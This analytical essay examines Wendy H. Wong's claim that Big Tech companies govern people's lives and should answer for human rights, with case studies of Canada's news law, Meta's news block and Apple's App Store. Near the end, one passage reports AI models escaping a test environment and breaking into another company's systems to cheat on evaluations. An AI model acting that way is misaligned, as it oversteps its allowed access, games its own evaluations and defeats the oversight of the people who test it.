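# Wendy H. Wong on Big Tech as governors of human rights

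## What does Wong argue, and where does the argument come from?

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, Okanagan, who studies how organisations other than governments make rules in world politics. Wong's early work dealt with activist groups such as Amnesty International. In later work on technology companies, Wong argues that Google, Meta, Amazon and similar firms now govern people's lives and should therefore answer for what they do to human rights.

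That conclusion fits poorly with how human-rights law developed. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after the Second World War, and the treaties and institutions that followed put duties on states. International law reaches corporations "only very rarely", Wong says in *We, the Data* (2023), a Schwartz Reisman Institute interview that shares its title with Wong's best-known book. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011, businesses should respect human rights, but the duty to protect them remains with states.

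In *We, the Data*, Wong (2023) defines Big Tech as corporations that generate and analyse massive quantities of data with machine learning to make predictions. Wong lists eight (Amazon, Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Tencent) and adds that many others are much smaller and not household names. Because the definition depends on what a company does with data, not on its size, it also includes most developers of AI systems.

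### From activist groups to technology companies

Wong's first two books are about international non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which have no police or power to tax but sometimes change what states do. *Internal Affairs* (2012) covers seven, including Amnesty, Oxfam, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. According to the University of British Columbia's page on the book, Wong attributes NGOs' success to their internal structure: the most successful groups set their agenda centrally and left local branches to carry it out. The usual explanation had been that an organisation had found the right cause or had the most money. In *A time for change?*, written for OpenGlobalRights, Wong gives the example of Amnesty's campaign against torture in the 1970s and 1980s. Amnesty kept nearly all its research in one secretariat, which made its information consistent and let it coordinate campaigners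 who wanted different things.

The same article addresses an objection from activists in the global South, who ask why organisations in wealthy Western cities should decide which rights matter most. Wong accepts that organisations cannot stay effective for long without being representative. Her work on technology returns, on a much larger scale, to the question of who gets to set rules for people who have no say in them.

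*The Authority Trap* (2017), which Wong wrote with Sarah S. Stroup, is about the few NGOs that other organisations, states and corporations defer to. These groups have authority, meaning that others accept their role as rightful. To keep it, they avoid radical positions that might damage their reputation. According to the University of British Columbia's page on the book, the more authority such a group has, the less free it is to change world politics. Wong sees Big Tech companies differently, because they rule through power and do not need others to accept their role as rightful.

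According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute interview, Wong's move from NGOs to data began with a conversation with a former adviser about AI's effects on human life. Wong then read technologists' writing and found that it often left out the social and political consequences completely.

### The argument in outline

Wong develops the argument over several texts. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. Daily life has become data. Phones, doorbells, transit cards and search engines record what people do, and companies keep and analyse the records.
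2. The companies that collect the data and run the platforms set rules for billions of people and enforce them. Meta, for example, decides through its "community standards" what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.
3. Setting and enforcing such rules is governing, whether or not a government does it.
4. Those who govern should answer for human rights.
5. Present arrangements hold mainly states to this, so human-rights obligations have to reach the companies too.

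The first two steps are descriptive, and the facts behind them are fairly easy to check. In a summary of *We, the Data* for the Next Big Idea Club, Wong says Meta's platforms reach more than 3 billion people, which is more than any government governs.

Step 3 depends on Wong's definition of governing, which the summary gives as creating order around shared expectations by setting rules and finding ways to enforce them. This definition is broad enough to include a football federation, which also makes rules and bans players who break them, yet nobody proposes to bring the federation under human-rights treaties on that ground alone. Step 4 therefore follows only if something distinguishes Meta from the federation. Wong's answer is embeddedness, meaning that people have built these companies' products so deeply into ordinary life that they can hardly avoid their rules.

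Wong supports step 4 by appealing to the purpose of human rights, which is to protect human beings against whatever restricts their bodies and capabilities. On this view, it shouldn't matter much who does the restricting. Wong's example in the summary, recorded in 2023, is Google and Facebook, which were then saying they would block access to news in Canada in a dispute over payments to news outlets. Wong thinks this affects freedom of expression and conscience, and the rights that depend on those two, such as education and assembly. Wong observes that businesses are supposed to respect human rights, but asks, "what if they don't?"

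### Datafication, and why data stick

Wong calls the first step datafication, which is the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday activities as digital data. Railways and electrification also remade societies by changing what people could do, but Wong argues that datafication changes people more personally because it captures nearly everything they do. In the interview, Wong dates the rapid growth of data to the mid-2000s.

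AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and Wong regards data as the most troubling of these for human rights because data reveal how people behave. Wong also holds that regulating data in effect regulates algorithms, so lawmakers need not open the "black box" if they put social and political limits on what goes into it. This is plausible for a system that predicts what a shopper will buy, but less so for a model that writes software, which depends less on records of people's habits.

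*We, the Data* opens with the Ring video doorbell, whose maker Amazon bought in 2018 for over $1 billion. Households install the doorbells to greet couriers or deter parcel thieves, but the cameras also film whoever walks past. Wong illustrates this with an invented family, the Madeups. The mother, Claire, counts fifty video doorbells on her ten-minute walk to the grocery store. She realises that they mostly film children, customers of nearby shops, and people who have to walk or take public transit to work. Few of these people chose to have a camera there.

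Wong calls data of this sort "sticky", like gum on a shoe, and gives four reasons. All of them apply to the doorbell.

- **Data are about mundane things.** Walking down a street is not something a person can give up in order to avoid being on camera.
- **Data are effectively forever.** Under Ring's subscription plans, owners can download footage and keep it indefinitely. Even where someone does delete it, the person on film has no way to know.
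- **Data are linked.** They travel from one dataset or user to another. By Wong's account Ring had partnered with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies, and the police could at one time ask owners for footage through a portal, without a warrant. After criticism, Ring took steps in 2021 to have the police make such requests publicly, in its Neighbors app. Police with a warrant can still get footage from Ring when the owner declines to share it.
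- **Data are co-created.** A record needs somebody who acts and somebody who wants to record the act. If either is missing there are no data.

The Madeups are fictional, and Claire's unease doesn't by itself show that anyone has violated a right. Her husband Jason replies that they are doing nothing wrong and that the cameras make the street safer, as many real owners would. The police partnerships are stronger evidence. Through them, the state came to use footage that households had recorded for their own convenience, under procedures that a company designed and later redesigned.

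The rest of the book relies most on the idea of co-creation. If the passer-by and the collector both make the data, then neither fully owns them, and someone can be clearly harmed even when the data have no clear owner. Wong therefore resists talk of "my data", and argues that privacy, property and the "right to be forgotten" all run into this difficulty. Data are also collective. A company learns little of use from one person's record but a lot from millions of records, which let it sort people into groups and make predictions about each group.

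### Four values

Wong focuses on the values behind human rights rather than asking how data affect each right, because there are dozens of rights and the effects may change as AI advances. René Cassin, who helped to draft the Universal Declaration, pictured it as a portico resting on four ideas: liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood. Wong keeps dignity and equality, but calls liberty "autonomy" and brotherhood "community".

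Autonomy means making choices freely and acting on them. Dignity is a person's worth, both in their own eyes and in how others treat them. Equality means treatment that is free of discrimination and meets a certain baseline. Community concerns membership and living among others. Wong warns that none of the four can be reduced to a simple definition.

Wong argues that people have until now understood these values in terms of physical integrity, the integrity of bodies that act, think and learn. Sticky data can damage these values without physically harming anyone. Pervasive recording makes it harder to decide independently. Records that last and circulate affect dignity because people can't tell how others will use them. The imbalance between the people who collect data and the people it describes harms equality, and community changes when neighbours get to know one another through camera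 feeds.

Wong also has a tactical reason for this approach. Public debate about data usually concerns privacy, which people who believe they have nothing to hide tend to dismiss. Wong thinks autonomy and dignity better describe the problem, which is that companies treat people as a means to profit. I think this is a fair explanation of why privacy campaigns stall. The drawback is that courts have long experience applying a right to privacy, whereas judges and regulators would get rather little guidance from "community" on what a company must stop doing.

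### Data subjects and data stakeholders

The usual term for a person whom data describe is "data subject". Wong, a political scientist, dislikes it because subjects, unlike citizens, have little or no part in making the law they live under. The word also suggests passivity, although people help to create the data. Wong prefers "data source" for the person and "data collector" for the organisation that gathers the data.

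Wong calls a source who claims a say in how collectors gather and use data a "data stakeholder". She rejects "data citizen", though it sounds attractive, because people are citizens of states, not corporations. She also rules out "shareholder" because, although shareholders have a formal voice in a company, not everyone can afford shares. Everyone can be a stakeholder, and human rights entitle everyone to a say because people hold these rights simply as human beings.

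For now this is mostly a hope. Wong acknowledges that a data collector hardly notices when one person gives up a device, while that person may lose a service they find invaluable. Acting together would help, but organising takes time and money, which people contribute more readily in small groups than in a group of billions. The movements in Wong's NGO research had a common cause, and their members knew they belonged to them. People whom an algorithm has sorted into a category usually don't know the category exists, so they can't easily organise around it. Wong wants the language of stakeholders and rights to give them a rallying point, as activists' agendas did for the ban on landmines, and proposes a right to data literacy so that people can use that language.

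### The main texts, 2021 to 2026

Wong gradually gave more prominence to the idea of companies as governors. In a 2021 essay for The Conversation, which the Royal Society of Canada republished, she described Facebook as global infrastructure. The essay appeared after Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked company documents and testified in the US Senate, and after a six-hour blackout of Facebook's services that October. Wong called most critics' focus on content moderation "a losing game at best" and pointed to the dependence on Facebook that the blackout had exposed. Small businesses ran on its services, thousands of other apps relied on its logins, and many people in some African countries reached the internet through it.

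Wong does not yet call Facebook a governor in that essay, and rejects a suggestion that governments treat it like a hostile country. Wong argues instead that regulation should be based on human rights, because they are among the few ethical frameworks that most of the world already accepts. The closing line says that Facebook needs to "protect and respect" human rights, which goes further than the Guiding Principles the essay cites. Those principles assign protection to states and only respect to businesses.

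*We, the Data* followed in 2023. Governance is an explicit theme of the book, though one among several, and one chapter covers Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and cites human-rights standards in its reviews. Governance is the whole subject of *Big Tech*, in which Wong (2024) draws on that chapter to argue that Big Tech companies are "global governors", a term from international relations for actors that exercise power across borders to affect policy.

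Wong presented the argument in several talks in 2025. According to Carleton University's account of its *Keynote Lecture* (2025) in March, the task for policymakers and citizens was to "govern the governors". In September, Wong argued in the Munk School's *We, The Data* (2025), a lecture on AI as a human-rights issue, that regulation must focus on the ubiquity of data in human life. That month Wong also took up the question "What Kind of Governor is Big Tech?" at McMaster University's *Research in Progress Seminar* (2025), and the same question was in the title of the University of British Columbia's *Law @ UBC Distinguished Speaker Lecture with Wendy H. Wong* (2025) in November. The McMaster announcement also mentions a book under contract with Penguin Canada, *Mirrored States: How to Govern Big Tech*.

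On 23 January 2026 Wong made the case in The Globe and Mail, under the headline "It's time Big Tech is held accountable for governing our lives". By October, in *Episode 4.26* of the CDSN (Canadian Defence and Security Network) podcast, Wong was discussing how to reward companies for behaving responsibly, as well as how to punish them.

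## In what sense do technology companies govern?

Political scientists distinguished governing from government well before Facebook existed. In 1992, James Rosenau coined the phrase "governance without government" for systems of rule that depend on shared understandings as much as on constitutions. In *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010), Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell shifted the focus to the actors who run these systems, whom they called global governors. Wong builds on both works in the 2024 article *Big Tech*.

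Global governors raise new issues, set agendas, write and carry out rules, and assess the results. Avant, Finnemore and Sell thought that governors' power to do these things depended on authority, the ability to get others to defer to them. This is clearly true of an NGO, which can do little once governments stop listening.

Wong counts large technology companies as global governors but thinks the category doesn't fully describe them. Other non-state actors mostly govern indirectly, by trying to influence what states decide when states invite them to the table. Wong describes Big Tech as the table itself, because the companies own the digital places where people talk, trade and organise. They can set terms there without first persuading a government to adopt them.

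### From making rules to making realities

Wong also thinks that scholars who look only for rules will miss how the companies "make realities". The companies use patterns they find in people's data to shape how people see the world and make decisions. One of Wong's examples is dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm changes prices as supply and demand shift. Two customers who buy the same thing an hour apart may pay different prices, although nobody has announced a rule. Wong also cites Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law". Software makes some actions possible and others impossible, so it often needs no separate enforcement.

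Wong makes two claims when she says that technology companies govern. The first is that a platform's design limits what people do on it, which anyone can confirm. The second is that the companies also shape what billions of people value and believe. This causal claim is much harder to support, and Wong offers examples rather than measurements.

Twitter, now X, is the simplest illustration. The company first limited messages to 140 characters, later allowed 280, and then sold longer posts and extra formatting to premium users. In doing so, it set a rule for how people communicate and created tiers of users with different entitlements. The software enforced the rule perfectly, but only on Twitter, so people could still write at greater length elsewhere, such as on a blog.

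Apple's App Store is a stronger case. Apple charged app developers a 30 percent commission, and developers who wanted to reach iPhone owners had to accept its terms. Spotify and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, protested for years. Wong identifies safety as the shared expectation here, since customers expect Apple to vet the apps they install. That expectation helps Apple justify its control of the store, which lets it collect the commission.

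Cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power over the internet, fits Wong's argument less well. Amazon and Microsoft dominate the market, with Google a distant third, and governments, businesses and most universities depend on it. But Wong's own definition of governance requires rules and a way to enforce them, so depending on a company, as a town depends on its electricity company, isn't enough to make that company a governor. The article gives no example of Amazon or Microsoft imposing a rule on its cloud customers, which Wong would need to make the case.

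### Power or authority?

The 2024 article is inconsistent about what allows the companies to govern. Wong first says that Big Tech differs from other global governors because it lacks authority. Later, discussing X and Apple, Wong writes that "the source of their authority" is their integration into everyday life.

Part of the problem is wording, because in the later passage Wong explains authority as the "ability to govern", which is looser than the ability to induce deference. By November 2025 Wong had settled on one answer, which appears in the University of British Columbia's abstract for the lecture "What Kind of Governor is Big Tech?" Wong says political scientists expect states to govern through both power and authority, and non-state actors through authority alone. Wong argues that Big Tech breaks this pattern because its embeddedness works like power, getting people to do what they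 otherwise would not do.

If Meta governed by authority, its users' continued presence would count in its favour, because they would be deferring to a rule-maker they accepted and could later reject. If it governs by power, they may stay only because they would lose too much by leaving. Their agreement to the terms of service is then weak evidence of consent. Meta could also lose the public's trust and still be able to make rules, so somebody outside the company would have to restrain it.

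The 2025 version therefore serves Wong's larger argument better, but it creates a difficulty. A blackmailer also gets people to do what they otherwise would not do, and we don't call that governing. To distinguish governing from blackmail, Wong needs the other half of her definition, order built around shared expectations, and shared expectations are fairly close to acceptance.

Some of Wong's evidence also suggests that the companies have authority. Early in the Covid pandemic, governments consulted Bill Gates and Google's Eric Schmidt, and Apple and Google cooperated so that contact-tracing apps would work across their phones. Wong presents this as the public turning to Big Tech while distrusting doctors, which is a case of deference. The companies probably have authority over some people, such as iPhone owners who like Apple's vetting, and only power over others, such as developers who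 resent its fee.

In an earlier abstract, for McMaster University in September 2025, Wong divides power further, using a typology by Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Compulsory power is one actor's direct control over another. Institutional power works at a distance, through rules and procedures. Structural power comes from people's positions relative to one another, such as employer and worker. Productive power shapes how people understand themselves and the world. Removing an app from a store would be compulsory power, while most of what Wong calls making realities would be productive power. Productive power can affect people without their noticing, as it did many Canadians after 2023.

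### Canada's news law and Meta's block

The Canadian news dispute that Wong cited in 2023 is a good test of the theory, because a state and two companies all made rules about the same thing.

The Government of Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) became law on 22 June 2023. It covers search engines and social media services that make news available in Canada, including by indexing or ranking it, and that have far more bargaining power than news businesses. In practice, it applied to Google and Meta. Operators must negotiate payment with news outlets and go to arbitration if talks fail. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) administers the Act.

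Meta responded with a rule of its own. In August 2023, it began blocking people in Canada from viewing or sharing news on Facebook and Instagram, whether from Canadian or foreign outlets (Fortune, 2023). According to *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (Karadeglija, 2026), Meta enforces this by blocking the web domains, pages and accounts it has identified as news outlets. Meta therefore also decides who counts as a news outlet. Some local television stations complain that it banned their pages but not their competitors' (Karadeglija, 2026).

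Users had no say in the block, but they found ways around it. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a study of the block's first year by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that people slightly altered web addresses, linked to outlets' posts on X and, above all, shared screenshots. In Facebook groups about Canadian politics, screenshots of news articles tripled within four months. In a survey of 1,463 adults in July 2024, 36% of Facebook and Instagram users said they had seen news or news links there in the past six months. Only 22% of Canadians knew the block existed.

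The Observatory compared about three weeks in mid-2023 with the same period in 2024. It found that Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across all the social media it tracked. Of 713 local outlets active on social media before the block, 212 had stopped posting anywhere. Some of these might have stopped anyway, since the industry was already shrinking, but Meta clearly caused the collapse on Facebook and Instagram. The Observatory found no sign that people looked for news elsewhere.

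The Canadian case supports Wong's view that technology companies can govern without authority. Most Canadians didn't know about Meta's rule, so they couldn't have accepted it as rightful, but it still changed what they read.

Meta was still bound by Parliament's rule, though, and complied with it rather than defying the state. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, points out that the Act left companies three options: stop carrying news links, negotiate payments or go to arbitration. iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Won’t Punish Facebook for Blocking News Links, Regulator Says* (2025) reports his view that Meta complied by choosing the first. That choice shifted the burden onto outlets and readers.

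Google chose to pay. According to the CRTC (2024), Google acknowledged in June 2024 that the Act applied to its search engine, and it agreed to contribute $100 million a year to Canadian news businesses through the Canadian Journalism Collective. In return it received a five-year exemption, and the payments rise with inflation (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The most likely reason for the difference is that removing news makes a search engine much worse but changes Facebook little.

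### How the dispute stands in late 2026

Meta was still blocking news in early December 2026, and the regulator, the CRTC, had done little about it. In *Broadcasting*, a letter to Meta's lawyers, CRTC vice-president Shortliffe (2025) said staff had noted Meta's steps to enforce its news policies and would keep monitoring. In early 2026 a group of local television stations asked the CRTC to force Meta to bargain, arguing that news still appears on its platforms. Meta replied that the stations had no standing and that it would take no further steps, according to *Broadcasting* (2026), a CRTC letter to the parties. By 21 November the application had gone 290 days without a decision, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* by the media-policy blogger howardalaw (2026).

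Meanwhile the dispute had become part of trade talks with the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed official, that Ottawa and Meta were close to a deal before those talks collapsed in August. In exchange for an exemption from the Act, Meta would have restored news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and funded two posts at the Canadian Journalism Collective. The culture minister, Marc Miller, declined to discuss it. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* that in early November Meta's policy director in Canada still hoped to restore news by the end of the year and thought a trade agreement would "very likely" settle the matter.

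On those terms Meta would get for almost nothing what Google pays $100 million a year for. The exemption would also be hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires a company to have signed agreements that compensate news businesses fairly, not just to intend to pursue them. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter to Miller dated 2 December, Unifor argued that any deal worth less than Google's contribution would be a step backwards. The government may already be moving away from the policy, however. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) argues that the 2026 budget largely abandons making platforms pay and replaces it with roughly $1.5 billion of public money for culture and news.

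So Meta may outlast the law, but if it does, that will be partly because Canada wants a trade agreement with Washington. The episode therefore also involves one state's power over another.

### When states overrule a platform

Apple has had less success in defending its rules. Wong noted in 2024 that regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere had begun to curtail its App Store practices after many years of complaints. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside the store. That month a US federal judge also held Apple in contempt for defying a 2021 order, won by Epic Games, to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying.

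Courts and regulators with the power to punish forced these changes after developers' protests alone had failed to. This suggests that platforms govern within limits that states can change when they choose to, though slowly. Nearly four years passed between the American order and the contempt ruling, and developers kept paying for much of that time.

The disputes over news in Canada and the App Store in Europe ended differently mainly because Meta had less to lose by withdrawing than Apple did. Meta could drop news in Canada and keep its users. Apple could escape European rules on app stores only by giving up a very profitable business in one of its largest markets. A state has the most control over a platform when the platform would lose too much by withdrawing what the state regulates.

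### Three billion users

Wong's comparison of Meta's users with the populations of states is numerically accurate, but the user count doesn't show how much Meta governs each person. It counts somebody who sends an occasional WhatsApp message the same as a shopkeeper who finds every customer on Instagram. Meta can't tax or imprison either of them, and its heaviest penalty is to exclude them, so a state of five million people controls far more of each person's life.

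People can also leave Facebook more easily than they can emigrate. They may lose contacts, groups and sometimes customers, and they lose more when all their friends stay. The Media Ecosystem Observatory found that 86% of Canadians still used Facebook or Instagram every month a year after the news block began. That is consistent with embeddedness, but so few Canadians knew of the block that we can't infer from this figure how many would leave over a rule they disliked.

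Scholars have argued for years about comparing technology companies with states. Anupam Chander wrote of "Facebookistan" in 2012, and Susan Benesch called a 2020 article "But Facebook's Not a Country". In *A Love Triangle?*, Tiedeke and Fertmann (2024) explain that a metaphor can inspire researchers but also steers them towards some questions and away from others. They criticize the habit of calling Meta's Oversight Board a court, which began with Mark Zuckerberg's talk of a "Supreme Court". They prefer to describe what the Board does rather than debate what it is.

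Comparing technology companies to states also calls for caution. Wong mostly avoids the problem by using "governor", a broader term than "state", but her population comparison and passing mention of "Meta's borders" still suggest a state. A reader who pictures Meta as a country will notice that it has no elections, but may overlook that its most effective move in Canada was something any shop can do, which is to stop stocking a product.

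### Is "monopoly" too narrow?

Wong thinks it is inadequate to treat the companies as businesses with too much market power, which is the obvious alternative if they aren't like states. The 2024 article ends by arguing that the economic idea of monopoly can't contain Big Tech's influence over human systems, and the 2025 lecture makes the same point.

In *Breaking up with Big Tech* (2025), Amnesty International, one of the NGOs that Wong studied earlier, presents the market power of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as a human-rights problem in itself. Amnesty concedes that not every market position these companies hold is an illegal monopoly, but claims that their combined power lets them set the terms of digital life for billions of people, with consequences for privacy, non-discrimination and access to information.

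The two positions are closer than they look. Neither treats the legal test for monopoly as decisive, and Wong says that embeddedness creates and reinforces market power. They would probably disagree about how much of the problem competition can fix. If regulators split Instagram from Facebook, users could leave either one more easily, and each company would have more reason to write rules that people like. But both companies would still record people's behaviour and decide what they may post, and each would still have an enormous number of users.

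Market power explains the App Store case well. Apple could charge developers 30 percent because they had no other good way to reach its customers, and more competition would directly address that. But market power explains only part of the Canadian case. Parliament treated the dispute as one about unequal bargaining power and tried to remedy it by getting publishers money. Wong was concerned that millions of people would know less about current events, and a fair price for links doesn't necessarily prevent that. Her broader diagnosis is more useful here, although competition law still offers more developed remedies.

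### AI developers without a social network

Wong's definition of Big Tech includes AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear whether they govern, because the 2024 theory is about platforms and neither company gained its position through a social network.

The article defines platforms broadly, as data-driven apps and online services that can exchange data with other companies' software. Chatbots fit this definition, as do the models that AI companies rent to other developers. AI companies also publish usage policies, train their models to refuse certain requests, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. A refusal works much like Twitter's character limit, because the software enforces the rule immediately.

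The phrase "making realities" may describe these companies even better than it describes X. A person who asks a chatbot about the news gets one composed answer instead of a list of sources. howardalaw describes Google rebuilding its search engine around AI-written summaries, even at the expense of advertising revenue, and Meta preparing to license news for its AI products from publishers it selects. Those choices will affect what people learn, much as the ranking of links did.

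Embeddedness fits some companies better than others. Wong's 2024 example is Apple's plan to build OpenAI's technology into its devices, which effectively forced the technology on buyers. The embedded company was Apple, which could replace OpenAI with another supplier. Developers that release their models for anyone to download have even less control than OpenAI. They can attach conditions to the licence, but they can't close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer.

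In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals" (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). This is a politician's judgement, not a measurement, but it is close to Wong's view. The same week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, briefed the Security Council on AI's risks. That briefing fits the older theory of global governors better than it fits Wong's revision, because the executives were guests of a body that states control and had authority there much as an NGO does. Their companies' power over people who consult a chatbot every day is closer to the embeddedness that Wong describes.

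## Why should human-rights obligations reach companies as well as states?

Even if technology companies govern, they may not have human-rights obligations. In *We, the Data*, Wong tells the story of Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two who had won a place in an American housing programme. When Aldaco came to collect her key, officials told her they had changed their minds because RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, had reported a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. The courts had expunged the conviction after she did community service and six months' probation, but other databases still held it. She sued RentGrow and lost.

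### What a harmed person can claim

Human-rights treaties bind states rather than companies, so human-rights law treats RentGrow the same way as Meta, a far larger company. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the states that join it to protect privacy. Aldaco might argue that the United States had failed to protect hers, but she could not bring that claim against RentGrow. She also could not take her claim against the United States to the committee that monitors the Covenant, because the committee hears individuals' complaints only against states that have agreed to the procedure, and the United States has not.

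The UN Guiding Principles do address companies. John Ruggie, a political scientist, wrote them as the UN's special representative on business and human rights, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. Shift, an organisation that promotes the Principles, lists their three pillars as the state's duty to protect, the company's responsibility to respect, and access to remedy. A company in RentGrow's position should look for the harm its reports might do, address it, and give people like Aldaco a way to complain.

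According to the official commentary, this responsibility applies "over and above compliance with national laws" (quoted in Shany 2025, *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*). RentGrow could therefore win in court and still fall short of the Principles. But Aldaco could not force RentGrow to meet them, because, as the guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* acknowledges, they are not in themselves legally binding.

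That left national law, and the courts decided that RentGrow had the right to use the information. Claimants with a better case may struggle too. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the British think tank IPPR, argues that civil procedure in the UK thwarts people who try to enforce their rights against technology companies.

Wong asks of businesses that are supposed to respect human rights, "what if they don't?" In Aldaco's case, nothing happened, because no legislature had given her a workable legal claim.

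The gap is wider where the state is itself the abuser. In *Does privacy exist anymore?*, an interview with The Creative Process, Wong says Meta's platforms fuelled genocide in Myanmar and Ethiopia. UN investigators found in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar. The Rohingya could hardly expect Myanmar to protect them from Facebook posts while its army was driving them out. Refugees who sued Meta in California in 2021 relied on American product-liability and negligence law, because no human-rights treaty gave them a claim against the company.

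### The missing premise

Wong needs another premise to conclude that Meta has human-rights duties because it governs, namely that these duties fall on whoever can secure or violate rights, state or not. Wong comes close to stating this premise in the 2021 essay on Facebook, writing that protecting human rights is critical "no matter who is potentially violating them".

Moral philosophy gives good support for extending human-rights obligations to companies. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) describes human rights as moral claims based on widely shared human interests, autonomy or dignity. Each of these is strong enough to create duties for other actors, and none is specific to states. The drafters of the postwar treaties focused on governments because governments had just committed the worst atrocities.

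Some newer rights also depend on companies in a way that older ones did not. Shany points out that most states were never able to uphold the right to move one's data to another service, or the right to be forgotten. A government that wants a search result about someone removed from Google, for example, can only order Google to remove it.

Extending human-rights obligations to companies is difficult because treaties bind those who agree to them. In the Creative Process interview, Wong describes human rights as obligations that "states have signed on for", and the 2024 article acknowledges that no human-rights treaty gives Meta any responsibility. So the premise may show that Meta has moral duties, but someone would still have to turn them into law.

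The premise also conflates the capacity to violate rights with the capacity to govern, which lead to different duties. Even a corner shop can violate rights by refusing to serve customers because of their race. Under the Guiding Principles, businesses of any size should already avoid such violations, so Wong doesn't need to show that Meta governs to conclude that it should respect rights. Governing matters for the more demanding duties, to protect people from one another and to secure their rights, because these require control over the conditions in which people live. Meta has some of that control when it decides what billions of people may post about one another. Wong's claim that companies govern therefore adds to the Guiding Principles only if companies must do more than respect rights. Her 2021 demand that Facebook "protect and respect" them suggests that she wants companies to do more.

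Wong credits Ruggie and the journalist Rebecca MacKinnon, among others, with the call to apply human rights to corporations. MacKinnon's argument is closer to Wong's. In *Consent of the Networked* (2012), MacKinnon argued that internet companies had acquired power over people's freedoms without their consent.

Wong can cite Ruggie for the view that companies have human-rights responsibilities of their own, but he designed the Guiding Principles to keep those responsibilities narrower than a state's. In 2003 a UN sub-commission adopted a set of Norms that would have made companies protect and fulfil human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence", which is close to the premise Wong needs. The sub-commission's parent body rejected the Norms, and in Fletcher Forum's *Business and Human Rights* (2011), Ruggie criticised them for intermingling the roles of states and businesses.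 He also doubted that binding law was the best route. Ruggie (2011) told an audience in London that he wanted the greatest reduction in corporate harm in the shortest time, and that there was no a priori reason to think a binding instrument would achieve it.

### AI and the people in the data

Wong treats AI as a human-rights issue because its data, unlike its computing power and algorithms, is about people. In the Creative Process interview, she says AI depends on "data about people, data taken from people", and compares this with her own research. Before interviewing activists, she had to pass a university ethics process that covered how people would consent, how they could withdraw, and what would happen to them if the data got out. She doesn't think the creators of AI put the same emphasis on the humanity in their data.

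Wong's reply to the AI researcher Samuel R. Bowman, published in the journal *Critical AI* in June 2025, makes the point in its title: *Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data*. Its subtitle places large language models in the context of human rights. Wong took up the same theme that September in the Munk School's Frank W. Woods Lecture. According to the School's announcement, she presented human rights as a major political innovation of the twentieth century, whose promise AI challenges in new ways because companies now collect data about everyday life.

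Wong argues in the Creative Process interview that excessive data collection violates autonomy and dignity, and that a company can't repair this afterwards by keeping the data private. If she is right, collecting data can do harm before anyone builds a model or leaks a file. She also told UBC Okanagan that companies use the data they collect to profile people and steer them towards particular outcomes.

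One remedy Wong favours is data minimisation, under which companies collect only the data they need. She would probably exempt fields such as climate science, where more data help. The rule suits a smart doorbell or a fitness tracker, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model because the developer can say it needs almost any text.

Some of the most serious recent AI incidents had little to do with data about people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for data that would help them cheat on evaluations. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) use the incident to make a different case for a human-rights approach. They argue that describing risk as something inside a model leaves it to the laboratories and their technical experts, and pushes aside accountability,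 rights and remedies. An independent investigation of the break-in treated governance as outside its scope, though it described several human decisions that contributed.

This argument covers cases that Wong's account of data misses. A company that releases a dangerous AI system can violate people's rights without recording anything about them. The premise about capacity also applies to that company, so Wong could accept Domino and Weedon's point, but she would have to give up the idea that regulating data is enough to regulate AI.

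### What exactly is Wong demanding?

"Human-rights obligations must reach companies" could mean that international law should bind Meta directly, as it binds Canada. It could also mean that states should keep the legal duties and regulate companies more strictly, or that human rights should serve as a moral standard for judging companies, whatever the law requires.

Wong's texts most clearly support stricter regulation. The 2021 essay presents human rights as "the underlying logic for any regulatory framework". In the Schwartz Reisman interview, Wong asks governments to enact better policies and criticises the United States for asking AI companies, which have a stake in the answer, to define AI.

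A moral standard also has plenty of support. Wong explains that norms are not legally binding but define acceptable behaviour, and that campaigners can rally around them. The moral and legal readings are compatible because norms sometimes become law, as happened with landmines.

The texts are least specific about companies' direct human-rights duties. Wong writes in the book that human-rights demands are no longer aimed almost exclusively at states, and according to Carleton University, her 2025 lecture there called for governing the companies in ways "beyond corporate regulation". That could mean binding them under international law, or equally that citizens should organise as data stakeholders. In these texts, Wong doesn't name a treaty that companies would join or a court that would hear cases against them.

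Wong's claim that companies govern matters most for the least developed reading of her argument, that companies like Meta should have the duties of a state. A state can regulate a carmaker without showing that the carmaker governs anybody, and people can condemn any company for serious harm it does. But giving Meta the duties of a state requires showing that Meta resembles a state in the relevant way.

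### Three attempts to stretch the law

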